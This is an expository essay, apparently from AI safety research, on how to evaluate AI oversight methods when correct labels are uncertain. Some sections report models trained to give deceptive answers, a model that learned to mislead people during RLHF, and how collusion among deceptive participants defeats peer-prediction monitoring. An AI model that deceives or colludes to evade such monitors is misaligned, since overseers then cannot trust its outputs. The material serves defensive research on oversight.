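1. The predictor estimates the probability of participant T's answer without seeing anyone else's.
2. It reads participant S's answer and estimates the probability of T's answer again.
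3. S receives the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities.
4. The procedure repeats with other pairs of participants, and with other predictors if there are any.

If $A_S$ and $A_T$ are the two answers, the score is

$$\log \Pr(A_T \mid A_S) - \log \Pr(A_T)$$

For example, the predictor might give T's answer a probability of 0.2 at first and 0.5 after reading S's answer. S then scores ln 0.5 − ln 0.2, or about 0.92. If S's answer was misleading and lowered the probability to 0.1, S would score about −0.69. Calculating either score doesn't require knowing which answer is correct.

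This does more than reward agreement, because a good answer can also help predict a bad one. For example, a student who solves a tricky problem can often guess which mistakes other students will make, while a student who gets it wrong is much less help in predicting a correct solution.

#### What the guarantee assumes

Under the main theorem, honesty is an equilibrium, which means that no participant can expect to gain by lying if all the others are honest. No other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. This assumes that all participants and predictors share the same beliefs about how everyone's honest answers are related.

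Qiu and colleagues call that assumption unrealistic and prove a second theorem without it. If the models' beliefs vary but come from the same population, honesty is approximately an equilibrium when there are enough participants and predictors. For example, suppose that seeing one answer never changes the probability of another by more than a factor of about 2.7, and that any two models' probabilities for an answer differ by at most the same factor. For four-option questions, the theorem requires about 1,500 participants and as many predictors to ensure with 95% confidence that no model can gain more than 0.1 by lying. Smaller groups may still work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

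Honesty here means that a model reports what it believes. If all the participating models trust a faulty sensor, their answers can be honest and help predict one another, but still be wrong.

#### When the judged models outgrow the judge

In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, to give deceptive answers. They then tried to restore its accuracy by training it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores to answers with low ones. The predictor was about sixty times smaller than the trained model. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on grades from a 7-billion-parameter judge, which was nearly as large as the trained model.

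Models asked to grade answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. The most surprising result is that peer prediction scores became better at separating honest from deceptive answers as this size gap grew, and the method still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times larger. The trend also held for a model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary RLHF, without any instruction to deceive.

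Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the predictor to a juror. A weak juror has to rely on an informant's testimony, so an honest informant helps a lot and a dishonest one does a lot of damage. Testimony makes little difference to a capable juror, who can work out most of the case alone. The scores therefore differ more when the predictor is weak.

The researchers also checked whether higher scores went to correct answers, using participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the correlation between score and correctness for judging models of several sizes:

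| Parameters of the judging model | Peer prediction | Direct grading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction did better than direct grading with small judging models but worse with larger ones. The researchers say all these correlations are low partly because each compares a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome. But that doesn't explain why some were negative. With the largest predictor, wrong answers tended to score higher than correct ones.

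The method also worked much better in some subjects than in others. Across narrower topics, the correlation between average score and average accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The mathematics result is mildly encouraging for the review team, whose reports involve a lot of calculation.

Collusion is a more serious weakness, because the theorems only cover a model that lies alone. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least half of the participants were deceptive. With a much smaller predictor, honest answers still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. An overseer comparing several copies of one model can't assume that only a minority would be deceptive.

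Peer prediction also ranks answers without estimating how many are right, so it would not give the team a detection rate. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing a predictor by trying several on a small set of tasks with known answers. The team would then still need some labels, and would have to assume that the best predictor on those tasks is also good on the team's reports.

### Challenging the evaluator

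*Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators* (De Wynter, 2025) proposes asking an evaluator to demonstrate that it can judge. Its No-Data Algorithm adapts a method from cryptography in which one party proves that it knows a secret by answering random challenges that it could not reliably answer without it.

The method needs a rubric, which is a list of yes-or-no criteria, and it assumes that the correct label follows from the criteria by some rule, such as a majority vote. The evaluator claims to know how to label each item. A verifier tests the claim in several rounds:

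1. The evaluator produces a second item that it says is similar to the original, with a label, and may not change either.
2. The verifier picks one of two challenges at random.
3. In one challenge, the verifier checks whether the two items give the same answers to the criteria as written.
4. In the other, it splits compound criteria into their parts and checks whether the items also match on those.
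5. If the evaluator fails a challenge, it fails on that item. If it passes every round, it succeeds.

The two challenges catch different mistakes. Suppose a criterion requires a report to have a control group or explain why it doesn't need one. A report with a control group and a report with an explanation both meet the criterion as written, but each meets a different part of it.

The measure of trust is the share of items on which the evaluator succeeds. When the evaluator fails on an item, the algorithm may also reverse the label, but de Wynter regards the success rate as the main result.

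#### What the bound guarantees

De Wynter's theorem gives a probability of $(1/4)^r$ that an evaluator that doesn't know the labels goes undetected for $r$ rounds, or 1 in 64 for the three rounds used in the experiments. De Wynter argues that a cheating evaluator can prepare an item that passes one of the challenges but not both.

However, an evaluator that is certain to pass one challenge will face that challenge half the time, so its chance of surviving a round is 1/2, not 1/4. Its chance of surviving three rounds is 1 in 8, and the verifier needs six rounds to reduce it to 1 in 64. The published bound would hold if a cheater also failed half the time on the challenge it had prepared for. Both calculations assume that the rounds are independent, but a language model may repeat a successful trick every time.

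Neither challenge compares the label with the correct one, a larger problem that more rounds can't fix. An evaluator that understands the criteria but combines them wrongly can pass every round. This happened in de Wynter's first experiment, in which two evaluators labelled strings of zeros and ones. They were a decision tree, which is a simple program that classifies items through a series of yes-or-no questions, and OpenAI's o3-mini.

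| Evaluator | Rule behind the labels | Items with every challenge passed | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Familiar | 100% | 62% |
| o3-mini | Familiar | 81% | 99.8% |
| Decision tree | Unfamiliar | 5% | 54% |
| o3-mini | Unfamiliar | 28% | 61% |

Both evaluators passed far less often on strings that followed an unfamiliar rule, so the challenges did show when a task was beyond an evaluator's ability. But on the familiar rule, the decision tree labelled more than a third of the strings wrongly and still passed every time, while o3-mini, which labelled nearly all of them correctly, passed less often. A team that used the success rate to choose between them would have picked the less accurate evaluator.

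The second experiment was more realistic. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, judged chatbot answers in West Frisian, a language with very little labelled data. Four native speakers provided labels for comparison. The model agreed with those labels 76% of the time and succeeded on about 87% of the items. When the labels followed a rubric that the model had not been given, agreement fell to about 52% and the success rate to about 1%. A smaller model that was not proficient in West Frisian succeeded on only about 35% of the items, even with the right rubric.

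These results suggest that the algorithm can detect an evaluator that uses the wrong criteria or doesn't understand the material. They are weaker evidence that it can find subtle errors, because GPT-4.1 was also the verifier and could have misread a criterion the same way in both roles. De Wynter had also used labelled examples to choose the prompts.

De Wynter states that the results are only as good as the rubric. If the review team's rubric has no criterion about sensors, a critic can pass every challenge and still approve every report that relies on the faulty sensor.

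### Ruling out one answer at a time

Experts in a narrow field can often rule out a wrong answer even when they can't identify the right one. A cardiologist, for example, may be unable to diagnose a patient but confident that the problem isn't the heart. A label that names one wrong option is called a complementary label. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from these labels alone.

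Suppose each question has $K$ options, with one expert responsible for each option. For every question, the team picks an expert at random and asks whether that expert's option is correct. The team learns the correct answer if the expert says yes, and otherwise rules out one wrong option. Because the team picks the expert at random, each wrong option is equally likely to be ruled out.

A correct model never picks an option that an expert has correctly ruled out. A wrong model has picked one of the $K-1$ wrong options, so it has a 1 in $K-1$ chance of having picked that one. If $A$ is the model's accuracy and $v$ is how often it picks the ruled-out option, then

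$$v = \frac{1-A}{K-1} \qquad\text{so}\qquad A = 1 - (K-1)v$$

In a hypothetical example, an AI system investigates equipment failures and names one of five subsystems as the cause. No engineer understands all five, but each can tell whether their own was responsible. One engineer is asked about each failure. In 400 failures where that engineer ruled out their own subsystem, the AI system had blamed that subsystem 30 times, or 7.5% of the time. Its estimated accuracy is therefore 1 − 4 × 0.075, or 70%.

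This estimate is much less precise than one from ordinary labels. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(A+K-2)(1-A)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{3.7 \times 0.3}{400}} \approx 0.053$$

so the 95% interval runs from about 60% to 80%. With 400 correct answers, it would run from about 65.5% to 74.5%. To match that precision, the team would need $1 + (K-2)/A$ times as many complementary labels, which is about 5.3 times as many, or 2,100.

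The random choice of expert is essential. If the team let engineers volunteer, they might mostly rule out subsystems that were obviously not involved, which the AI system would rarely have blamed. If this lowered the rate from 7.5% to 3.75%, the estimated accuracy would rise to 85% even though the system had not improved.

The formula also magnifies the experts' mistakes. Suppose 2% of the engineers' denials are wrong, meaning the subsystem they ruled out was the true cause. If these mistakes are unrelated to the AI system's own, the system will have blamed the true cause in 70% of those cases, and the estimate falls from 70% to 65%. Shared mistakes can instead raise the estimate. If the engineer and the AI system both wrongly rule out the true cause, the formula counts the system's error as evidence of accuracy.

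Yin and colleagues tested the estimator on standard exams, mostly using OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, 300 complementary labels gave an average accuracy estimate of 77.0%, compared with 78.0% when measured with all the correct answers. But the estimates from three runs had a standard deviation of 12.5 points, compared with 1.7 points for 300 ordinary labels. Estimates that combined a few ordinary labels with many complementary ones varied much less.

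The researchers created the complementary labels from the answer keys, because collecting real ones on tasks beyond any single expert would have cost too much. The experiments therefore confirm that the formula works when the labels are right, but don't show how reliably specialists can rule out answers.

The method also requires a fixed list of options. Yin and colleagues suggest that software engineers could use it to trace a bug, with each engineer confirming that it didn't come from their part of the product. The review team could use it for reports that choose among known causes, but a verdict of "flawed" or "sound" has only two options, so ruling one out means knowing the answer.

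### Labels that fit together

A last group of methods tries to get the labels from the model itself. A language model may be able to tell true statements from false ones even if people can't, and unsupervised elicitation tries to draw out this ability without any correct labels. Many of these methods look for coherent labels. For instance, if a model marks a claim as true, it should mark the opposite claim as false.

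One method, contrast-consistent search, presents each claim to the model twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no". It then looks for a pattern in the model's internal activations that gives the two versions confident and opposite scores. Another, bootstrapping, has the model label some examples, shows it those labels as a guide for labelling more, and repeats this several times.

Truth is only one of many ways to divide statements coherently. They can also be divided by whether a left-wing person would say them, and the opposite of that property is just as clear. A method that rewards only coherence may find whichever division is most prominent in the model.

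*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* introduces datasets that test for this and for two other difficulties. It also tests easy-to-hard generalisation, in which a method learns from correct labels on an easy task (here, deciding which of two numbers is larger) and then judges a harder one.

#### Prominent features other than truth

In one dataset, a model had to identify which of two solutions to a school mathematics problem was correct. The researchers added a sentence in which a professor gave the answer from one of the solutions, chosen at random. This reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding odd punctuation to one solution instead usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its verb tense by less than 2. The researchers think the professor's opinion reduced accuracy the most because,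 of the three changes, it was the most prominent to the model.

Another dataset contained statements by politicians, each labeled for factual correctness and political leaning. With a prompt about which statements were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than correctness. The exceptions were methods that combined many different patterns in the model's activations.

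#### Unbalanced examples

Another test used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. Because real attacks are rare, the researchers varied the share of safe sequences in the training examples from 50% to 99% and 100%. They measured the chance that a method rates a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

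When 99% or 100% of the examples were safe, no method scored above 0.75 except easy-to-hard generalisation, which reached 0.87 with the larger of two models. That method never uses the unbalanced examples, so the imbalance can't affect it. With the smaller model it scored 0.67, less than contrast-consistent search achieved on balanced examples.

On the mathematics problems, contrast-consistent search did worse than usual when all the training solutions were correct, but about as well as usual or better when all of them were wrong. The researchers had expected both kinds of imbalance to cause trouble.

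#### Questions without a correct answer

The last difficulty is that some questions are too hard for the model or have no factual answer. The researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, such as views about the right to bear arms. A good method should give confident scores to the mathematics solutions and intermediate scores to the opinions.

None of the methods did this well, even though some could rank correct solutions above incorrect ones more than 80% of the time. Every method scored below 60% on a measure where 50% means equal confidence about both kinds of statement and 100% is ideal. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) explain two of the failures in their post about the study, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Some methods had learned to tell mathematics from politics, and bootstrapping had ended up marking all the politically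 liberal answers as correct.

#### Failures that nobody sees

The researchers tried two remedies. One combined several patterns from the model in the hope that at least one tracked the truth, and the other added labelled examples from an easy task. Both helped in some tests, but neither worked reliably.

The study used only Llama models from 2024, which had to answer without reasoning first. Newer models that can reason may do better. The study also left out methods that retrain the whole model, and its test that mixes mathematics with political opinions is less realistic than the others.

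The researchers could see all of these failures only because they had the correct labels. Someone who used the same methods to check whether an AI system was breaking the law in ways people would not notice would have no such labels, and could trust a failing method until it caused serious harm.

The review team can partly test for this without knowing which reports are sound. It could choose half of the reports at random, add a sentence to each saying that a senior colleague approves of it, and then compare the labels for the two halves. The added sentence doesn't change the quality of the work, so if it changes the labels, they depend on something other than soundness. But the team would have to repeat the test for every misleading feature it could think of.

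## Is anything truly ground truth?

Methods that work without labels still assume something about the judges' errors, and the surest way to test that assumption is with correct labels. The review team eventually has to treat some verdicts as correct, even though people can always question how it knows they are.

Leike conceded as much in 2023, when Filan asked him about flaws that only seem like flaws. He had said that tampered answers provide ground truth if someone can verify why they are worse, but he then withdrew the term. It was not truly ground truth, he said, "just as nothing really is truly ground truth", though an experimenter can do various things to become very confident. His remark could mean any of the following:

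- There is a correct verdict, but nobody can be completely certain what it is.
- Every label comes from some procedure, such as a test or an expert's reading, and any procedure can go wrong.
- For some tasks there is no correct verdict to find.

An evaluator who is only uncertain about a verdict can check again. If the procedure is at fault, repeating it doesn't help, and the evaluator needs a different one. If there is no correct verdict, more checking is useless until somebody decides what the task was meant to achieve.

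### A program, a list of names and two proposals

Suppose a program has to put numbers in ascending order, and someone gives it 3, 1, 2 and gets back 1, 3, 2. The output is wrong, whatever anyone thinks of it. The tester could still be mistaken about what happened, for example by running an old version of the program or comparing its output with a mistyped answer. But a second person can run the program on another computer and reread the instructions. Some doubt remains in theory, but an evaluator can ignore it.

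Suppose a program is meant to sort customers by surname, and it puts de Vries under D. Dutch directories usually file that name under V, and Belgian ones under D. Leike said in the same interview that whether something is a bug can be ambiguous, because people describe what they want from a program in ordinary language. If whoever commissioned the program has a filing convention, a reviewer can find the answer by asking. If nobody ever considered the matter, ten reviewers who vote on it are choosing a convention rather than finding out whether the program already had a bug. But vague instructions don't make every verdict arbitrary. If the same program also left out every tenth customer, that would be a bug on any reading of the instructions.

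Choosing the better of two research proposals is harder because the choice mixes facts with values. Say proposal A has an 80% chance of a modest result and proposal B has a 10% chance of a major one. How likely each is to succeed is a factual question, though nobody may ever learn the answer. Researchers who agree on both chances should prefer B only if they think the major result is worth more than eight times as much as the modest one. One may think it is worth five times as much and another twelve times. Philosophers disagree about whether one of the two must be mistaken, and the evaluator has to proceed without an answer.

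Some pairs of proposals avoid this difficulty. If A is more likely to succeed and its result would matter at least as much by anyone's standard, A is better however people weigh likelihood against importance. Inserting a flaw into a proposal is a way to create such a pair, so it can work even on tasks where most comparisons have no agreed answer.

### A judge that is better than its standard

The effects of using a fallible label as the standard are easy to underestimate. Suppose an AI overseer reads 1,000 reports, of which 200 are flawed. It flags 95% of the flawed reports and 5% of the sound ones, so its sensitivity and specificity (the share of sound reports it passes) are both 95%. The team doesn't know which reports are flawed, so it scores the overseer against a review panel that flags 90% of flawed reports and 10% of sound ones. The panel's errors are independent of the overseer's.

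| | Panel calls them flawed | Overseer flags these too |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed reports (200) | 180 | 171 |
| Sound reports (800) | 80 | 4 |
| Total | 260 | 175 |

The team would calculate a detection rate of 175/260, or about 67%, for an overseer that really detects 95% of flaws. Most of the shortfall comes from the 80 sound reports that the panel wrongly labeled as flawed. The overseer correctly passed 76 of them, but the team counts those 76 as missed flaws. Even a perfect overseer would score only 180/260, or 69%.

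In general, let $p$ be the share of flawed reports, $D$ and $F$ the overseer's detection and false alarm rates, and $s$ and $g$ the same two rates for the panel. The apparent detection rate is

$$\frac{p\,s\,D + (1-p)\,g\,F}{p\,s + (1-p)\,g}$$

The overseer's apparent detection rate depends heavily on how common flaws are. The same overseer would appear to detect 86% of flaws if half the reports were flawed, but 12.5% if one in a hundred were, because most of the panel's flags would be wrong when flaws are that rare.

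A worse overseer can score higher than a better one on such a test. Suppose overseer A is the one described above, and overseer B is only as accurate as the panel and shares half of its mistakes.

| | True detection rate | True false alarm rate | Apparent detection rate | Apparent false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer A | 95% | 5% | 67% | 7.4% |
| Overseer B | 90% | 10% | 81% | 6.8% |

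A developer who trusted these scores would choose B on both counts. Training an overseer to match the panel would likewise reward it for learning the panel's mistakes.

If the team knows the panel's error rates, it can undo the distortion. The panel calls 26% of all reports flawed, so the true share of flawed reports is $(0.26 - 0.10)/(0.90 - 0.10)$, or 20%. If $x$ is the share of reports that both the panel and the overseer flag, and $q$ is the share that the overseer flags, then

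$$D = \frac{x - g\,q}{p\,(s-g)} = \frac{0.175 - 0.1 \times 0.23}{0.2 \times 0.8} = 0.95$$

This correction assumes that the errors are independent. For overseer B it gives a detection rate of 115%, which is impossible, so the team can at least tell that something is wrong. With fewer shared errors, the correction would give a believable rate that is still too high. The team also has to get the panel's error rates from either a better standard or the latent-class methods that estimate everyone's errors together.

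### Researchers' agreement as the standard

Evaluators of research ideas often have only a panel's judgement to rely on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. They write that on the tasks that are hardest to verify, evaluators "have to use human judgment as ground truth". They looked for cases where researchers' judgements match, because people often disagree.

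Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety then scored proposals from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. Four researchers worked on each question, first alone and then in two pairs. The members of each pair discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Because the pairs worked separately, Baig and colleagues could check one pair's preferences against the other's.

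| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Chance agreement would be 50%. Discussion alone did not help, and overall agreement fell slightly. Agreement was clearly better than chance only when a researcher was strongly confident after a discussion, and that result rests on 65 comparisons. Averaging a confident researcher's first score with their partner's gave 57%, so the conversation seems to have added more than a second opinion would.

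The researchers then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. To get enough of them, they also compared proposals written for different questions. This gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. They then limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs.

To estimate how well a human expert would do on these pairs, Baig and colleagues randomly picked one score for each proposal from the researchers who had not discussed it with the person who gave the label. The preference implied by those scores matched the label 77% of the time. The more usual measure of agreement gave 83% on the 50 pairs where a single outside researcher scored both proposals. Other ways of applying the limit on appearances gave results from 70% to 82%.

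The best of nineteen models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the worst 41%. Each figure has a margin of error of roughly ten points, so most of the models are hard to distinguish from one another or from random guessing. Seven scored below 50%, but that may mean very little on a test of only 92 pairs, since someone guessing on every pair would score under 45% about one time in six.

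The gap between 77% and 60% is also less certain than it looks. Four proposals each appear in ten pairs. On the other 52 pairs, the researchers' estimated score falls to about 70% and Fable 5's rises to 62%. An eight-point gap on 52 pairs could easily be luck. One researcher supplied about 40% of the labels, and on 16 of the 92 pairs, most of the outside opinions disagreed with the label.

The calculation for imperfect standards applies here too. Suppose each pair has a better proposal, the labels and the outside researchers are equally reliable, and their errors are independent. An agreement rate of 77% then implies that each is right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would score about 87% on this benchmark, and a model that scores 60% would be right about 64% of the time. The gap between the researchers and the model would then be 87% to 64%, which is wider than the 77% to 60% that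 the benchmark shows. But nobody can check these assumptions from the scores alone, and it is doubtful that every pair has a better proposal.

### What the researchers disagreed about

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. If the model's sorting is roughly right, all three readings of Leike's remark apply to the same set of proposals.

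In 32% of cases, somebody had misread a proposal, both researchers had found the text confusing, or one of them did not know about earlier work. Talking can fix such mistakes. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. One of them may well be right, but finding out which would take an experiment. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently, and these cases are the most likely to have no correct verdict. In 5%, it was unclear how far a proposal answered its question, which resembles a vague specification. The remaining 19% had other causes.

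Models may lose marks because they weigh importance and novelty differently from the human labellers. Five models judged which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. Their overall preferences correlated closely with their judgements of importance (0.56 to 0.83) and hardly at all with their judgements of novelty. The human labels correlated more with the models' judgements of novelty (0.36 to 0.51) than with their judgements of importance (at most 0.23). The benchmark can't show whether the models' low scores reflect poor judgement of what is important or partly reflect a difference in taste, with the models caring less about novelty than the ten researchers who supplied the labels.

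Another tendency of the models is easier to call a mistake. When both proposals in a pair answered the same question, models often chose the one that answered it more directly, although they were told to judge the idea itself. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five models on these pairs by an average of 17 points, but there were only 18 pairs.

The main test asked models to predict the score that a particular researcher had given. This question has a definite answer because the score is on file, but it is more about the researcher than the proposal. When the models were asked for their own judgement instead, Fable 5 again scored 60%, while Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%. Evaluators can often get a more certain label by changing the question, as the main test did, but they then have to argue that the new question is still the one that matters.

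### What filtering for agreement leaves out

In each of the 92 pairs, somebody was confident and saw a big difference. After discussion, only 65 of the 353 comparisons between proposals for the same question came from a strongly confident researcher. Someone who allocates research funding would have to decide the other 288 as well. A model could do well on the clear cases and add nothing useful on the close ones, where a person would most want help.

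These filters remove random mistakes but not shared ones, such as the review team's trust in a faulty sensor. A critic that noticed the fault would lose marks for each correct objection, as overseer A did. Similarly, an unusual proposal that most researchers undervalue would either drop out of the benchmark or enter it with the wrong label.

Baig and colleagues filtered pairs by confidence and score gaps, not by agreement. If they had kept only pairs on which the outside researchers agreed, agreement would have been 100% by construction. However, they justified the filters by showing that filtering raised agreement in the same data, so the 77% figure may be slightly too high. They think their way of sampling scores makes it slightly too low. When they collected preferences on 24 more questions, with proposals generated somewhat differently and only four of the researchers taking part, agreement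 was much lower.

Without any filter, the standard can be too noisy to show anything. In a separate comparison with no discussion or confidence ratings, human-written and model-written proposals each won about half the time. The reviewers also agreed with one another only about half the time, so Baig and colleagues attributed the even split mostly to noise rather than to the proposals being equally good.

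An evaluator who distrusts agreement can score research judgement by its results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a model designs a series of experiments on a fixed problem, another AI system carries them out, and the score depends on how much progress results. The best attempt by a human expert sets the baseline for each of the eight tasks. The best model, Opus 5.5, reached that baseline with 2.3 times less compute for experiments (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

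The best model therefore beats experts when judged by results but trails them when judged by agreement. The two benchmarks don't contradict each other, because they test different skills in different models. Sherburn gave every participant the same problem and a numerical measure of success, which removed most of the questions the safety researchers disagreed on. The results can show who solves a problem with the fewest experiments, but not whether the problem was worth solving. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) instead uses citations to published papers, which exist for research on any question but also reflect fashion and the authors' fame.

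### How physicists came to trust thermometers

Scientists have built reliable measures without a trusted standard before. To check that a liquid expands evenly as it warms, someone has to compare its height in a tube with the true temperature, which requires a thermometer they already trust. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) how physicists resolved this circularity.

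People first judged temperature by touch, which is a poor guide but better than nothing. Early instruments showed only that one thing was warmer than another, and people accepted them because their readings mostly agreed with touch. The instruments were also more consistent, so people began using them to correct touch. For example, if someone warms one hand, chills the other, and puts both in lukewarm water, the water feels colder to the warmed hand than to the chilled one. The instrument gives the same reading for both, so everyone concludes that touch is wrong.

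To put numbers on the temperature scale, physicists needed fixed points such as the boiling point of water. But these points turned out to vary, since water boils at different temperatures depending on the air pressure and even the vessel. Physicists learned to control this variation using the imperfect thermometers they already had.

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer without assuming that any of them was right. He reasoned that instruments of a trustworthy type should at least agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he varied the density of the air inside, so he preferred them. His test could rule out a type of thermometer but not prove one correct, because instruments of the same type can all be wrong in the same way.

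The review team can apply Regnault's test to its AI judges by changing something that should make no difference. When Baig and colleagues reversed the order of the two proposals, some models' stated probabilities shifted by as much as 25 percentage points on average. Models with larger shifts also tended to match the human labels less often (a correlation of −0.46). This agreement between a check that needs no labels and a check against fallible labels gives some support to both.

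Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Each stage uses an imperfect standard to build a better one, which may then show where the old standard was wrong. So the label that a judge must match at the beginning doesn't have to remain the standard.

Psychologists reached a similar view about mental tests. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl asked how to validate a test when nobody has a fully adequate criterion for what it measures. One of their examples is the Binet intelligence scale, which psychologists first took seriously because children's scores agreed with their teachers' judgements. Decades later, when a child scored highly but the teachers thought the child was stupid, psychologists no longer concluded that the test had failed and instead looked for what was distorting the teachers' judgement. Cronbach and Meehl compare this with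 how thermometers replaced touch as a way to judge temperature.

Under their approach, a researcher states how the quality in question should relate to things that people can observe, and then tests as many of those relations as possible. Applied to an overseer's skill at finding serious errors, this gives predictions such as:

- Detection should rise when reviewers have more time.
- Blatant errors should be easier to find than subtle ones.
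- A harmless edit should not produce more flags.
- Overseers who do well on inserted flaws should also do well on natural ones whose existence a test has confirmed.

No single prediction validates the score, but a score that satisfies many of them is harder to dismiss. But a failed prediction is ambiguous. If more time doesn't help, the score may not measure skill, the theory that more time helps skilled reviewers may be wrong, or the experiment may have gone badly. Cronbach and Meehl list the same possibilities for psychological tests. A researcher who always blames the theory or the experiment can keep defending a bad test indefinitely.

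The comparison with thermometers also has a limit. A new way of measuring temperature doesn't change the boiling point of water, but AI developers often train models on the overseer's verdicts, and the models then learn to produce work that gets good verdicts. An overseer that was accurate last year may therefore be less accurate on this year's model, so the team would have to repeat its tests.

### The sceptical argument

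Someone could take Leike's remark as a reason to give up on evaluating oversight altogether:

1. To evaluate an oversight method, someone has to compare its verdicts with correct ones.
2. They can do this only if they know which verdicts are correct.
3. They know this only if the labels are certain.
4. No label is certain.
5. Therefore, nobody can evaluate an oversight method.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. The premise that labels are never certain is hard to deny, since even the label on a failing program could come from a mistake in the test. The premise that evaluation needs a comparison with correct verdicts is a little too strong, because Regnault's test can expose a bad instrument without one, and a single contradiction proves that a judge has made an error. But such tests only show faults, and the evaluator still needs some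 standard to say how accurate a method is.

To evaluate an oversight method, an evaluator needs a reference that is more reliable than the method, or one whose errors are independent of the method's. The argument that evaluation is impossible without ground truth assumes that labels have to be certain, which is its weakest premise. Nobody applies that premise elsewhere, because it would also mean that nobody can tell whether a kitchen scale works.

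For yes-or-no verdicts, it is possible to calculate what a more reliable reference provides. Let $m$ be the method's error rate, $e$ the error rate of the labels, and $d$ the rate at which the two disagree. When the method is wrong, either it disagrees with the label or the label is wrong too, so $m$ can't exceed $d + e$. When the two disagree, either the method is wrong or the label is, so $m$ is at least $d - e$. Together,

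$$d - e \;\le\; m \;\le\; d + e$$

If the labels are wrong 1% of the time and the method disagrees with them 15% of the time, the method's error rate is between 14% and 16%, so the doubt about the labels hardly affects the answer. If the labels were wrong 15% of the time, the same disagreement would put the method's error rate anywhere from 0% to 30%. Both ranges hold whether or not the method's errors are independent of the label errors.

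Independent errors can make up for unreliable labels. If the labels are equally likely to be wrong about flawed and sound reports, and their errors are independent of the method's, then

$$m = \frac{d - e}{1 - 2e}$$

If the labels are wrong 20% of the time and the method disagrees with them 29% of the time, the method's error rate is 15%. The method is more accurate than the labels, and the evaluator can still measure its accuracy. The evaluator can also find out which of two methods is more accurate without knowing the label error rate $e$, because the better method will disagree with the labels less often as long as they are right more than half the time. With these labels, a true difference of ten points would appear as six, so the evaluator needs more data but can still identify the better method.

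A sceptic can ask how the evaluator knows that the labels are reliable or that the errors are independent. If the evaluator cites another set of labels, the sceptic can ask the same question about those. Chang's history suggests that this chain doesn't have to start from something certain, because people can improve a standard while using it. Checking the stated reason for a flaw can also shorten the chain, since running a program on one input takes less trust than accepting an expert's opinion of the whole program. This is a good reply only for tasks where such checks exist.

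It fails when no available reference meets either condition. If an AI system judges reports better than any human expert, the experts are less reliable than the method they are supposed to test. They would still be useful if their errors were independent of the system's, but the system learned from human text and ratings, so it probably shares some of their mistakes. Agreement counts can't rule this out, as the shared blind spot example showed. An evaluator can still find some of the system's errors, but can't put a trustworthy upper limit on those that remain.

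It also fails when the evaluator needs more precision than the labels allow. Labels that are wrong 1% of the time can show that an overseer errs on about 15% of reports, but not that it errs on fewer than one in 1,000, because at that level nearly every disagreement will be a mistake in the label. An overseer whose rare failures would be catastrophic needs labels that are at least that reliable, or a separate check of each disagreement, though checking disagreements won't reveal errors that the overseer and the labels share.

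When there is no correct verdict, "more reliable" has no meaning. The evaluator can still choose a group of people, write down the standard they endorse after discussion, and measure how closely the overseer follows it. A score of 90% would then measure agreement with that group. The same overseer could score 60% against the standard of another group that weighs novelty and importance differently, and neither group would be wrong.

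## How much confidence several imperfect checks give

To check its oversight method, the review team could run a trial with inserted flaws, test its reviewers on old reports whose errors have since been found, and compare their verdicts with a few three-month audits. Each of these checks can mislead. If the method passes all three, how likely is it to be good?

Suppose a good method passes each check 90% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time. Before testing, the team thinks its method is as likely to be good as bad. If the checks are independent, a good method passes all three with probability $0.9^3$, or 0.729, and a bad one with probability $0.2^3$, or 0.008. The probability that a method with three passes is good is therefore

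$$\frac{0.729}{0.729 + 0.008} \approx 0.99$$

### One blind spot behind three checks

Now suppose that half of the bad method's passes come from one shared blind spot. For example, the people who insert the flaws, the people who corrected the old reports and the auditors may all trust the same faulty sensor. In 10% of cases the bad method's fault lies in that blind spot, and it passes everything. In the other 90% it passes each check with probability 1/9, independently. Its pass rate on any one check is still 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9, or 20%, so no single check looks worse than before. But the probability that it passes all three is now

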